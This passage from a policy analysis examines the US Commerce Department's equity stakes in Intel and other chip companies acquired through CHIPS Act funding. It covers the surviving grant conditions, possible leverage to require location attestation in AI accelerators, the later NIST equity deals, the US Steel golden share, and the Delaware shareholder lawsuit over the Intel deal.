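- The limits on joint research and technology licensing with foreign entities of concern remain in force.
- Intel must spend the grants on eligible costs, which excludes factories abroad, dividends and share buybacks.
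- Restrictions remain on transactions that would give control to prohibited persons or foreign entities of concern.

Intel warned investors in its *Form 8-K* (2025) of 29 August that Commerce could still demand repayment of some or all of the money if the company broke these rules. Some of the clawback therefore survived the exchange, although Intel's first announcement might have left the impression that none did. Intel said in it that the "claw-back and profit-sharing provisions" on the $2.2 billion already paid would be eliminated.

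Some of the surviving clauses may be weaker than they look. Commerce can treat a breach of the change-of-control restriction, or of the promises to workers that the statute requires, as a default only "during the Period of Performance". The amendment redefines that period to end when Intel has paid eligible costs equal to the full award, and Intel had to certify that it had already done so before it could collect the $5.695 billion. On a plain reading, the period was over almost as soon as the new terms took effect, so breaching either duty no longer carries a contractual penalty. The clawback for unfinished projects has a similar problem, because under the new definition the projects are complete once Intel has spent that amount. A court might read the clauses differently to avoid making them pointless. Intel's summary still mentions the change-of-control restriction among those that survive,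 but leaves it out of the list of requirements that "will continue to apply".

The ten-year limit on expanding in China doesn't depend on that period and runs until late 2034. It is the strongest condition the government still has on the grant money.

### Asking Intel for a location check

Suppose Commerce wanted Intel to build location attestation into its next accelerator, so that the chip would answer timed pings with signed replies. Suppose Intel refused because the feature would cost money and might put off some customers.

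Commerce's vote would give it little influence over whether Intel builds the feature. Commerce could propose a resolution at the annual meeting, or support one from a pension fund that shared its concern, but it would have to vote against the resolution if the board opposed it. If the board recommended the resolution, Intel would presumably be willing to build the feature anyway. Even a free vote would not help much, because Intel is a Delaware company, and section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts a company's business under the management of its board. Shareholders elect the directors and approve certain large transactions, but they don't choose what goes into a chip. A shareholder who wants a different product has to persuade the directors or replace them, and Commerce has agreed to vote for the board's candidates.

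The exception for Intel's relationship with the government lets Commerce vote freely only when a proposal before the shareholders would damage that relationship. An official might argue that Intel damages the relationship by refusing a security request, but when Intel's managers reject a feature, there is no proposal to vote on. The exception would help in the unlikely case that shareholders tried to prohibit Intel from cooperating with the government on chip security.

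To negotiate well, Commerce would want to know which security circuits Intel's designs already included, how much a location check would cost and when the next tape-out was due. As a shareholder, it has no special right to this information. The original funding agreement had a reporting annex, which might have given officials more regular contact with the company, but the amendment deleted it.

The warrant could help only if Intel wanted to sell most of its foundry before August 2030. Commerce could then offer to waive the warrant in return for the location check. At the October share price, the waiver would be worth about $11 billion, more than any other part of the agreement could offer Intel, and it might persuade the company to accept much more than a firmware change. But such a sale is what the government most wants to prevent, and Commerce would be giving up its main protection against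 it.

The surviving grant conditions concern Intel's factories, research partners and spending, so if an Intel accelerator turned up in a Chinese military laboratory, that would not in itself breach any of them.

Commerce may also change the share agreement without Intel's consent "to the extent required to comply with" later changes in federal statutes, a power Intel listed among the risks to investors. If Congress passed the Chip Security Act, Commerce could amend the agreement where necessary to comply with it. But Intel would have to obey the Act anyway, as would chip companies in which the government owns no shares. Commerce can't use the clause to add requirements that Congress has not passed.

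In the Secure Enclave programme, the government is a customer as well as a shareholder. Intel kept its duties under the programme after the exchange, and as of June 2026 it had yet to receive about $2.9 billion of the money. As a customer, the government can ask for functions that it could not ask for as a shareholder. If the programme's specifications do not already include attestation, the Pentagon could try to add it in return for extra money or time. It has good reason to want attestation, because it needs to know that a chip in a weapon or an intelligence system is genuine.

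A location check is less useful on chips made for the military, because the government already knows where its own equipment is. The accelerators that matter for export control are the ones Intel sells to cloud companies and foreign data centres. Once Intel had designed a signing circuit for the military, it could reuse the design in those accelerators at a lower cost, which would remove one of its objections, but the decision would still be Intel's. Commerce could threaten to withhold Secure Enclave payments until Intel agreed. But withholding them would delay chips the military wants, and at present share prices Intel's other shareholders might not much mind if the payments stopped.

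### More leverage or less?

The government has less contractual leverage over Intel than it had before the exchange. In early August 2025 it still owed 72 per cent of the grant and could refuse to pay until Intel reached the next milestone. It was also entitled to regular reports and a share of unexpected profits, and Intel was bound by more commitments. The government exchanged these terms for shares that it must vote as the board wishes and a warrant that concerns only the ownership of the foundry. The exchange gave it no right to ask for a product feature.

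The original agreement did not require governance features either, so Commerce lost bargaining leverage rather than a power to demand them. The opening clauses of the share agreement record that Intel "requested" the payments and that Commerce was willing to make them only if it received shares. For a few weeks, Intel wanted billions of dollars sooner than its contract allowed. Commerce asked for equity, but it could have asked for a promise to put location attestation into every Intel accelerator from, say, 2028, with repayment if Intel removed it. It is doubtful that the CHIPS Act would have allowed such a term, but Intel would have had a strong reason to agree to it.

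Before the grants became shares, the government's threat to cancel them was never very believable. Intel had lost $3.7 billion in the first half of 2025. It was also, by its own description, the only semiconductor company doing both research and manufacturing for leading-edge logic chips in the United States. The government had subsidised Intel for that reason and was unlikely to ruin it over a milestone, let alone a location check, and Intel's managers surely knew this. The unpaid $5.7 billion did give Commerce a useful way to delay and renegotiate payments.

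The better argument for the exchange is that a large shareholder can get a company's attention without a contract. Intel told investors that the deal might make the government its largest shareholder, and warned that this position, combined with the government's "substantial additional powers" over laws and regulations affecting the company, could limit which transactions it pursued. If the Commerce Secretary calls to ask for a location check, Intel's chief executive will take the call and probably try to agree, because he has export licences, tariffs and future contracts to think about. A contract clause requiring the board merely to consider the request would therefore add nothing.

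This is probably right about the telephone call, but most of the influence it describes does not come from the shares. A few weeks before the deal, when the government owned no Intel shares, President Trump demanded that the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. The government could use export licences and tariffs to put the same pressure on a chip designer in which it owned no shares. The shares add a closer public association between Intel and the administration, which makes an open quarrel more embarrassing for both.

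The shares also give the government a reason not to press Intel too hard. If Intel lost sales because its chips had a location check and a competitor's did not, its share price would fall, and each one-dollar drop would reduce the value of the shares that Commerce owned in June by about $290 million. That loss is small compared with a serious security risk, but officials who present the stake as a profit for taxpayers would have to explain it. They might prefer to impose the requirement on every chip company at once so that Intel was not at a disadvantage.

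Informal influence is also a poor fit for features that must work for many years. A request might well persuade Intel to add a location check to one generation of accelerators, particularly if the check needed only new firmware. But it would not oblige Intel to keep the feature under a different chief executive, or after the government had sold its shares. If Intel removed the check in a later update, it would not breach the share agreement, and Commerce would have to make another informal request.

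## Do the later government stakes give more control than the Intel one?

Most of the later stakes give the government less control than the Intel one. Commerce has votes at Intel, though it has promised to cast nearly all of them as the board wishes. By October 2026 it was announcing new stakes as "non-voting". Since the Intel deal, no company that has agreed to give up shares for CHIPS money has announced a condition on what its chips must do.

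### Shares become a standard term

Commerce wrote equity into its funding rules a month after the Intel deal. On 24 September 2025 its CHIPS Research and Development Office, part of NIST, invited applications for research funding and warned that applicants might have to hand over shares, warrants, intellectual property licences, royalties or a share of revenue (NIST, 2025). The law firm Covington described this as a departure from earlier CHIPS programmes. In April 2026 the office added an Investment Fund, which lets it invest in a company without funding a particular research project. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), advised applicants to expect to issue equity or something similar.

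The first taker was xLight, a start-up developing a laser light source for the machines that print the finest chip circuits. In December 2025 NIST announced a non-binding letter of intent to give xLight up to $150 million in exchange for $150 million of equity. The investment could make the government xLight's largest shareholder, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Semiconductor Company xLight to Receive $150M in Federal Incentives* (Bowden, 2025).

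By May 2026, equity had gone from a possibility to a requirement. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies* made funding for nine quantum computing companies conditional on a "minority, non-controlling" stake in each. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* set the same condition in July for a group working on AI hardware. In October, Commerce offered money to four makers of power chips and materials and said its shares would carry no votes, the broadcaster CNA reported.

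Commerce didn't announce any required product features in these deals, so the last column of the table shows what the money is for. Most of the sums are upper limits.

| Recipient | Sum | Stage | Government's votes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLight | $150 million | Letter December 2025, final award June 2026 | Not stated | Prototype light source for chip printing |
| IBM, for its new company Anderon | $1 billion | Letter May 2026 | Not stated; non-controlling stake | Quantum chip foundry |
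| GlobalFoundries | $375 million | Letter May 2026, final award September 2026 | Not stated; non-controlling stake of about 1% | Quantum chip foundry |
| Atom Computing | $100 million | Letter May 2026, final award November 2026 | Not stated; non-controlling stake | Quantum computers |
| Diraq | $38 million | Letter May 2026, final award November 2026 | Not stated; non-controlling stake | Quantum computers |
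| D-Wave, Infleqtion, PsiQuantum, Quantinuum, Rigetti | $100 million each | Letters May 2026 | Not stated; non-controlling stakes | Quantum computers |
| SandboxAQ | $500 million | Definitive agreement June 2026 | None | New materials for chipmaking |
| GlobalFoundries | $300 million | Letter July 2026 | Not stated; non-controlling stake of 1% | Optical links beside AI processors |
| Extropic | $75 million | Letter July 2026 | Not stated; non-controlling stake | New type of AI processor |
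| Kepler, Multibeam, Thintronics, OBSIDIA, Aeluma | $245, $140, $50, $34 and $30 million | Letters July 2026 | Not stated; non-controlling stakes | Memory, packaging, insulating layers, component checks, optical parts |
| Helion, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Vertical Semiconductor, Sibelco | $175, $85, $73 and $56 million | Letters October 2026 | None | Power chips and pure quartz |
| GlobalFoundries | $955 million, redirected within an existing grant | Amendment October 2026 | Not stated; stake of about 4% under a separate agreement | Photonics, silicon-germanium chips, packaging |

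A "non-controlling" stake may still carry votes, since someone who owns 1 per cent of a company can vote freely without controlling it. SandboxAQ told Reuters, in *Trump Administration Pivots to Buying Stakes in Critical Sectors* (2026), that the government's shares come with no vote and no board seat. Its lawyers at Skadden also call the stake non-voting in *SandboxAQ Announces Agreement With US Department of Commerce* (2026). Commerce will get a royalty if the company develops new materials and licenses them to manufacturers, so it has an interest in how well they sell. It has no announced say in what the materials are, though NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Definitive Agreement with SandboxAQ* sets out the four areas of research the money must cover.

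Everything in the table except the October amendment is research money, totalling $3.93 billion. By late November 2026 Commerce had signed final agreements for at least $1.16 billion of it, or 30 per cent. The rest was still at the letter stage, when Commerce can investigate the company further and either side can withdraw. xLight waited six months between its letter and its final award (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight*, 2026), and Diraq waited about as long (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq*, 2026). A start-up waiting for its money would probably listen to a request for a product feature. The final awards were for the same sums as the letters, and NIST announced no new conditions with them.

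NIST also left the share terms out of some of these announcements. Its *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with GlobalFoundries* (2026) gives only the sum and the purpose, and The Vanguard USA's *Commerce Finalizes $100M CHIPS Award to Atom Computing* (2026) notes that the share terms were missing for Atom too. A private company could therefore have accepted a product condition without the public knowing. That seems unlikely, since officials who had obtained a location check would have had good reason to announce it.

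Commerce has also used CHIPS money in mining and metals. Reuters lists a 10 per cent stake in USA Rare Earth, which is in line for $1.6 billion of CHIPS funding. It also lists a $210 million CHIPS subsidy for a Korea Zinc smelter in Tennessee, part of a deal that gives a joint venture and American investors about 10 per cent of the company. These deals are part of a much larger portfolio. *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, a tracker run by the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, counted 29 federal deals involving ownership since January 2025, worth $26.5 billion, and Commerce had made 16 of them.

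### GlobalFoundries reopens its grant

GlobalFoundries resembles Intel more than the start-ups do because it already had a signed manufacturing grant, which NIST lists at $1.45 billion. According to the trade site ExecutiveGov, the grant supported a $13 billion investment plan over about ten years, including a new factory in New York State. Japan then agreed, as part of its trade deal with the United States, to invest up to $21 billion in two new factories at the company's site in Malta, New York. The company told KSAT that its federal money would now go to other work (*GlobalFoundries to open 2 new chip plants in New York*, 2026).

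On 14 October 2026 Commerce amended the grant to move up to $955 million into silicon photonics (chips that carry data as light), silicon-germanium chips and advanced packaging. The grant total stayed the same, and GlobalFoundries raised its planned investment in its New York and Vermont sites to $5 billion. Under a separate agreement, Commerce will take a stake of about 4 per cent in the company.

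The government had already arranged two smaller stakes in GlobalFoundries. The company announced the first, of about 1 per cent, in May alongside the quantum award, and SiliconANGLE's *GlobalFoundries to receive $300M in federal funding for silicon photonics research* (2026) reported another 1 per cent in July. GlobalFoundries' chief executive, Tim Breen, put the new total at about 7 per cent in The Korea Times' *Japan to invest up to $21 billion in two US chip factories* (2026). The announced figures add up to 6 per cent, and rounding may explain the difference.

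Commerce's 7 per cent stake in GlobalFoundries would not decide a vote even if Commerce could vote freely, because Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, owns most of the company. Commerce got more by amending the grant than it could get from the shares, because it persuaded GlobalFoundries to expand particular product lines. These include the first US source of silicon interposers, the bases that connect processors to memory inside a package. This influence is useful because a packaging plant could one day install governance hardware, but GlobalFoundries, like TSMC, builds what its customers design.

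Unlike at Intel, the government will also own part of the two new fabs. In principle, the owner of a fab can refuse to make a chip that lacks a location check. The terms Breen and the company have described are financial. The two countries split the cash equally up to a set amount, after which 90 per cent goes to the United States. GlobalFoundries will run the fabs and deal with the customers, starting with Apple and the Japanese chipmaker Renesas.

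### The veto over US Steel

A golden share gives its owner a veto over named company decisions, whatever the size of the holding. The US government has one in US Steel, and it got it by giving permission for a takeover. In January 2025 President Biden blocked Nippon Steel of Japan from buying the company, using his legal power to stop foreign takeovers that threaten national security. President Trump let the purchase go ahead in June 2025 after the two companies signed a national security agreement and agreed to issue the share. It lets the government appoint one independent director, and US Steel needs the president's consent to:

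- cut the investment it promised in the national security agreement;
- change its name or move its headquarters;
- move its legal home out of the United States;
- transfer production or jobs abroad;
- make a large purchase of a competing American business;
- close or idle certain American plants, or take certain decisions on trade, labour and foreign supplies.

CFR's *How the Government Invests* singles out this veto among the federal deals it reviews. The veto gives the government far more control than its Intel shares do, but the listed decisions concern where US Steel operates and what it owns, not the type of steel it makes.

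A chip designer could issue a similar share with a different list of actions that need the government's consent, such as releasing firmware that turns off a location check. But a veto can only block actions, so it couldn't make the company build the check in the first place.

The government would also find it hard to repeat this bargaining position. Nippon Steel could not complete the purchase without the president's approval, so refusing the golden share would have meant losing the deal, while a company that refuses a CHIPS award loses only the award. The president's power over takeovers applies to foreign buyers, so it would give the government leverage over an American chip designer only if a foreign company tried to buy it.

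### What would a stake need?

If Commerce wanted a designer to put location verification into its accelerators and keep it there, it would need a covenant, a binding promise in the investment agreement. The company might promise that every accelerator it tapes out after 1 January 2029 will answer location pings with signed replies, and that it will not disable the feature while the chip is in service. The promise should continue after the government sells its shares, because otherwise officials would have to choose between taking a profit and keeping the feature.

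None of the announced deals contains a covenant like this. The closest terms are in NIST's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2026), which sets the rules for the research money. Congress requires Commerce to protect the resulting inventions from foreign adversaries and, as far as possible, to have them produced in the United States, so the office puts terms on both into its awards. These conditions apply to a technology after the laboratory work is done. They cover where a company makes it and who controls it, but they don't tell the company what to build.

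Commerce would also need enough information to check whether the company was keeping its promise. Commerce's engineers would have to see the chip's architecture before tape-out, while a change was still affordable, and test later firmware. On paper, the research awards give Commerce better access to information than the Intel stake does, because every recipient must file financial, performance or technical reports. NIST also screens research applicants, their investors and their key staff for foreign influence before making an award. But Commerce gets the reports because it funds the research, and it cannot count on them once the funding ends.

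Staged payment is Commerce's best existing tool. In an award with several phases, Commerce pays for the first phase at the start and for later ones only if the work has gone well and still fits the office's priorities, which is a much looser test than a construction milestone. Extropic, for example, might receive its $75 million in three equal phases. Commerce could pay the second $25 million when the architecture included a signing circuit and the third when a test chip answered pings correctly. After that, it would have no money left to withhold. NIST expects awards to last five years, which might be long enough to develop an on-chip meter but not to get it into most accelerators.

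A conditional warrant could extend the pressure. Intel's takes effect only if the company gives up majority ownership of its foundry, and CFR describes one in the mining company Trilogy Metals that depends partly on a road being built. A chip designer's warrant could take effect if the designer removed the location check. If a designer had 100 million shares at $50 each, the warrant might let Commerce buy another 10 million for a cent each after a breach. The company would still be worth about $5 billion, but it would have 110 million shares, and Commerce's would be worth about $455 million, almost all of it at the other shareholders' expense. The penalty would rise with the share price, so it would not become trivial as the company grew. However, Commerce would make money from the breach it was supposed to prevent.

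The research rules also allow Commerce to ask for a licence to intellectual property, which might be more useful than shares. If a small company developed a tamper-resistant meter with public money, Commerce could obtain the right to offer the design to every chipmaker without needing a lasting hold over the inventor, though designers would still need a reason to use the meter. The rules cover supply chain verification and "provenance and security standards", so such a proposal could probably qualify.

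Two of the companies in the table do work related to AI chip governance. OBSIDIA is developing a way to detect counterfeit or malicious components without damaging them, which protects chip buyers but does not check on them. Extropic is the only one with an award for designing a new AI processor, which uses natural heat fluctuations to solve problems that involve probability. Commerce could reasonably try out a product covenant with Extropic before the final award. It would learn how to write and enforce one but gain little control over today's AI, since companies train their large models on other chips.

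### Are the stakes good policy anyway?

The administration defends the stakes mainly as a return for taxpayers. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, called the Intel stake "a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund". Shares give the public part of the gain when federal money makes a company more valuable, whereas a grant leaves all of it to the company's owners. Intel is the obvious success. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, reported that the stake, acquired for $8.9 billion, was worth $42 billion in July. The profit is still large after Intel's shares fell in October, but it remains unrealized until Commerce sells.

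*Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that public investment can supply capital for long projects and encourage private investors to follow. It notes that substantial private investment in Intel followed the government's. This is a fair argument for rescuing a chip factory, but a weaker one for adding governance features. Under the Investment Fund's rules, officials must consider how likely an investment is to make money, so any customers lost because of a location check would have to count against the deal.

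Critics say officials are picking winners and may pick their friends. Commerce can answer that Congress told it to choose companies when it created the grants, and that it spread its quantum money across seven developers with competing technologies. That addresses the charge of betting on one company, but the government still has a financial reason afterwards to keep helping the companies it chose.

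Disclosure is a harder problem for the administration. Roytburg found no consolidated public list of the government's holdings, and private companies such as xLight file nothing with the securities regulator. During the 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, Congress gave its bank rescue fund a special inspector general, an oversight panel and regular audits. A Treasury spokesperson told Roytburg that agencies report their stakes differently because they acquired them under different legal powers. An agency could still publish each agreement, with trade secrets removed, whatever power it had used.

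The government also regulates the companies it partly owns. It decides which chips Intel and its competitors may export, and a rival that loses a licence may wonder whether the government's Intel shares influenced the decision. Roytburg adds that accounts in President Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage the trust that holds his assets. CSIS finds the passive terms of the Intel stake somewhat reassuring. Those terms do make political interference less likely, but they also weaken the shares as leverage.

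A published covenant would be easier to defend than shares the government can vote as it likes or a private phone call, because it would give the government one narrow right and competitors could read exactly what the company had promised. But it would bind only companies that had taken the money, and customers could buy from the others.

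## Is taking shares for grants lawful, and how much was obtained by pressure?

The CHIPS Act does not mention shares. The government stakes that came with CHIPS money rest on Commerce's view that it may take shares anyway, and an Intel shareholder has asked a court to reject that view. As of early December 2026, no court had ruled on it. The lawsuit has made public some of Intel's notes and minutes from August 2025, when officials gave the company four days to agree to the deal.

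### The shareholder's case

The shareholder sued Intel's directors, the Commerce Department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 5 March 2026 in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law. *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026) accuses the directors of giving the government $11 billion of stock for "no meaningful consideration" after threats.

In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, so any damages the directors had to pay would go to Intel. A board normally decides whether its company sues, so the shareholder must first ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. Paisner says it would be futile because most of the directors approved the deal, feared the president and could be personally liable. Intel opposes the suit.

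On 10 April, Commerce moved the case to the federal court in Delaware (Bloomberg Law, *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court*, 2026). It used a law that lets federal agencies and officers take cases against them out of state courts. The docket lists two motions to dismiss dated 21 May, one from Intel and its directors and one from Commerce and Lutnick (Justia, *Paisner v. Tan et al*, 2026). Judge Richard Andrews will hear the case on 10 December, according to Stan's *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (2026).

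A judge deciding a motion to dismiss asks whether the plaintiff would have a valid claim if the facts he alleges were true. If Andrews lets the case continue, he will not have found that anyone extorted anything. He could also dismiss it without approving the deal, by ruling only that the shareholder should have gone to the board first.

### Does any law let Commerce take shares?

Paisner argues that Congress created a fund for grants and loan guarantees, and that neither the CHIPS Act nor any other law lets an agency acquire stock in a public company in these circumstances. He says only Congress can make the government a part-owner of such a company.

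Commerce replied in May that the Act allows it to "enter into ... transactions as may be necessary", including payments in a form that Congress left open, according to the L.A. Times column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give*. The quoted words appear to come from 15 U.S.C. 4659. An official would also need that clause to add a chip feature to a grant. Commerce has already used its power to require payments to make large recipients share unexpected profits, and it reads the Act as letting it take shares as payment too.

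That argument has some merit, because a share of a company's profits and a share of the company are economically similar. But Congress has been explicit when it wanted the government to receive securities. In 2008 it required the Treasury to take warrants or similar securities from banks whose troubled assets it bought, with limited exceptions. In 2020 it let the Treasury take warrants, preferred stock and other securities in return for payroll support to airlines. The CHIPS Act has no such provision.

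Past practice also favours the shareholder. The administration cites the CHIPS Act, the Defense Production Act and other supply-chain laws for its equity deals. CFR notes that earlier governments used these laws for subsidies, grants and loans that did not dilute existing owners, and calls the change "potentially illegal".

In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the rule that judges must defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In February 2026 it also rejected President Trump's use of an economic emergency to justify broad import tariffs, as Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* mentions. The tariff case involved a different law and doesn't settle this one. Still, Commerce is asking a court to find a large power in a few general words, and on the text the shareholder seems to have the better argument.

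A ruling on this point would also affect governance features. If "such terms as the Secretary considers appropriate" lets Commerce take a tenth of a company, it probably also lets Commerce require an attestation circuit. If a court reads the clause narrowly, Commerce would find it harder to defend a feature condition, although it could still argue that attestation is closer to the Act's security aims than share ownership. A narrow reading would also put the later CHIPS stakes in doubt, even where companies received new money for their shares, because Commerce needs legal authority for those as well.

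### Was Intel already owed the money?

A contract normally requires consideration, meaning each side gives or promises something in return for what it gets. Promising to do what one already has to do usually doesn't count. Paisner says Commerce promised nothing beyond its existing obligations, since it was paying Intel money the company had already earned or had a right to receive.

Some of his evidence comes from statements by Intel and the administration. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, told investors in December 2024 that the grant was "an ironclad agreement". Lutnick said on CNBC that the money "was already committed under the Biden administration" (quoted in Grant, *Lutnick*). On 25 August 2025, three days after the deal, Trump posted "I PAID ZERO FOR INTEL".

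The claim is only partly right. At the end of June 2025, Intel had requested $850 million for completed work, which Commerce owed it. The other $4.8 billion of the early payment still depended on milestones, and Intel announced in July that it was slowing construction in Ohio. Immediate payment without milestones was therefore worth something to Intel. Trump's boast may be good evidence of how he saw the deal, but it does not determine what Intel gained from the contract.

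A rough estimate of Intel's gain depends on whether it would otherwise have earned the $4.8 billion. If it would have earned the money in equal parts over five years, receiving it all at once was worth about $0.8 billion at an interest rate of 8 per cent. If it would have missed every remaining milestone, it gained the full $4.8 billion. The shares it issued to Commerce for this money were worth about $6.8 billion at the August price of $24.80. Even on the second estimate, then, Intel gave up about $2 billion more than it gained, before counting its release from profit sharing and other duties. One could also count the removal of the risk that Commerce would refuse to pay at all, but a party to a contract shouldn't get much credit for withdrawing its own threat to break it.

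A deal can have consideration even if the price was bad, because courts generally ask only whether each side gave something. Under Delaware law, directors' judgement of the value a company receives for its shares is also conclusive unless there was actual fraud. The shareholder also claims waste, which would require him to show that the exchange was so one-sided that no sensible businessperson could have accepted it. That would be difficult because the company received billions of dollars in early cash.

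His argument is stronger for the escrowed shares. Commerce promised to make the Secure Enclave payments "on the terms and conditions" of an award it had announced in September 2024. Intel must still do the work to get this money, and now it also gives up a share for every $20 it receives. Taken alone, that part of the deal gave Intel nothing new. But a judge might treat the whole agreement as one bargain in which the early cash paid for both sets of shares.

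Intel's lawyers respond that the directors did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants, as Stan reports from WIRED's account of the case. Intel also claimed a benefit that is harder to price, saying in its May filing that the deal "aligns the U.S. government with Intel".

### What if the contract is void?

The shareholder can win on illegality even if Intel received a fair price. He argues that if Commerce had no authority to take shares, the contract is void, meaning it never had legal effect. Intel had warned investors that a court or another branch of government might find the transactions "unauthorized, void or voidable". A voidable contract stands until an injured party cancels it. Companies routinely disclose such risks, so the warning is not an admission, but it shows that Intel knew of the problem.

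Paisner asks the court to cancel Commerce's shares and warrant, release the escrowed shares to Intel and award damages. He does not ask Intel to repay the $5.7 billion. A judge might be reluctant to let Intel both keep the early payment and get its shares back, and might restore the original grant agreement instead. Commerce would then lose a profitable investment but could recover some of the contractual leverage it gave up, such as required reports and project milestones.

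The shareholder also objects to Commerce's promise to vote with the board. He says the directors took control of 9.9 per cent of the votes for themselves when they could have issued non-voting shares. The government had not publicly asked for votes, and Lutnick said the plan would bring no governance or voting rights (Bloomberg Law, *US Seeks Intel Stake Without Governance Rights, Lutnick Says*, 2025). The shareholder wants the whole agreement declared void. If a court struck down only the voting promise, however, Commerce would keep its shares and could vote them freely, so the suit would have given the government more influence over Intel.

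### August 2025

The public pressure on Intel first targeted its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. On 5 August 2025 Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Intel's chairman about Tan's investments in Chinese companies and his earlier job running Cadence, a chip-design software firm that had admitted illegal sales to a Chinese military university. Two days later Trump wrote that Tan "is highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately", without giving evidence or details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Urges Intel CEO to Step Down, Calling Him ‘Conflicted’* (2025).

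Tan met Trump, Lutnick and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, at the White House on 11 August. Afterwards Trump praised Tan's "amazing story" and said members of his Cabinet would continue the talks (Woodhouse, 2025, *Trump says Intel CEO has ‘amazing story,’ sets Cabinet talks*).

Accounts differ on whether the two men discussed shares that day. Trump later said he had told Tan that the United States should be given 10 per cent of Intel, and that Tan had replied, "I would consider that." He also said Tan had "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion. *Inside Intel's Tricky Dance With Trump*, a Wall Street Journal article based on interviews and republished by Hindustan Times, described the stake as what Intel gave in return for the truce. But Tan did not mention a stake when he reported to the board on 14 August, according to the unsealed filings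 described in the L.A. Times column. Paisner infers that Tan and Trump made the deal at the White House and the board merely signed it, but Trump may have embellished his account afterwards.

The record is clearer from 18 August, when a Commerce lawyer, David Shapiro, called Zinsner. According to Intel's notes of the call, Shapiro warned the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He said the president expected to announce a deal on those terms that Friday. In a summary sent to the directors, Shapiro accepted that they could refuse, but added that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict. He also told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. WIRED quoted both documents in its report, which Stan relays.

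Lutnick discussed the plan publicly the next day. The board met on 20 August and found the economic terms "not, in their current form, attractive to the company", according to its minutes. The directors preferred to renegotiate, but two days later, on the Friday Shapiro had named, they approved the deal and Intel announced it.

This account of what Shapiro said comes from Intel's own records, which no court has tested. But Intel's staff wrote the notes before anyone sued, and a milder version would help Intel's defence now, so there is little reason to think they exaggerated. The shareholder interprets Shapiro's words as a direct threat, and it is hard to see how else a company in Intel's position could have understood them.

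Some evidence suggests that Intel got concessions. According to the L.A. Times column, the term sheet Commerce sent on 20 August asked for warrants over another 9.9 per cent of the company. The final warrant covered 4.9 per cent, so if the column's first figure is right, Intel got the warrant cut by about half in two days. The 9.9 per cent stake and the Friday deadline did not change.

Paisner also says that Skadden, the law firm advising Intel, had a conflict of interest. In March 2025 it had promised the administration $100 million of free legal work, including work for Commerce. He says Intel's directors approved the deal without properly examining whether it was legal. Even if there was a conflict, it does not prove that Skadden gave bad advice.

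He makes no separate claim of duress. In contract law, a party that signs because of an improper threat and has no reasonable alternative can usually cancel the contract, but it has to object promptly, and Intel is instead defending the contract. Intel could have refused in August 2025 and sued for any money Commerce wrongly withheld, but a court might have taken years to award it, and Intel needed cash. Kasanmascheff reports in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in* that a person familiar with the talks gave WIRED this explanation. Intel's poor finances were part of why Shapiro's warning worked so quickly, so it is difficult to say how much of the result came from each.

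### Can a grant require something unrelated?

The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions also bars the government from using a benefit, such as a grant, to make someone give up a constitutional right, even when it could refuse the benefit entirely. None of the four claims in the Intel suit relies on this doctrine, but a company that objected to a chip-feature condition might rely on it.

The best-known rule, that a condition must relate to the grant's purpose, comes from cases about states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), Congress withheld some highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Supreme Court allowed this because the drinking age was related to safe travel, one of the main purposes of the highway programme, but it said that financial pressure could at some point become compulsion. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the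 Court found that Congress had reached that point by threatening to withhold states' existing Medicaid funding if they refused to expand the programme. That funding was more than a tenth of a typical state's budget.

Both rulings protect states as governments, so a company can't simply rely on them. A closer case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), about private groups that received federal money to fight AIDS. Congress required them to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the requirement for American groups, because Congress can decide what a programme pays for but cannot use the money to control what recipients say outside it. An earlier decision, *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), favours the government because it lets Congress make funding conditional on any requirement it could constitutionally impose directly.

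If a grant for an Intel fab in Ohio required every accelerator made there to respond to location pings, the condition would probably pass even the test for grants to states. It would apply to the output of the factory the grant paid for, and Congress passed the programme partly for national security. If Commerce extended the condition to accelerators that Intel designs but TSMC makes in Taiwan, it would look more like regulation of Intel's whole business than a condition on the funded factory. But a company has no constitutional right to sell a chip without a location check. Congress can set technical standards for products in interstate and foreign trade, and under *FAIR* it could attach the same standards to a grant.

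The company could try a free-speech argument, since firmware is code and some courts have treated code as speech. Apple made this argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but the FBI withdrew its request before a court decided. Customers might object under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. Their case would be stronger against metering than against a rough location check, because metering reveals something about how they use the chip. Their case would be weaker if the reports went to a private company and officials saw only failures.

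A company would probably challenge the condition on statutory grounds first. Congress wrote the conditions in the cases above, but it has not passed a statute directing Commerce to require governance features. A judge who found that Commerce had exceeded its authority would not need to decide the constitutional question.

The Intel shares fit the doctrine somewhat better than a chip feature would, because they are property. In cases about building permits, the Supreme Court has held that a government may demand land or money from an applicant only if the demand is clearly connected and roughly proportional to the project's effects. A tenth of Intel is not obviously proportional to the cost of releasing a grant early. But these cases concern land, and a court would have to extend them considerably to cover a subsidy contract.

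### Using pressure to get a chip feature

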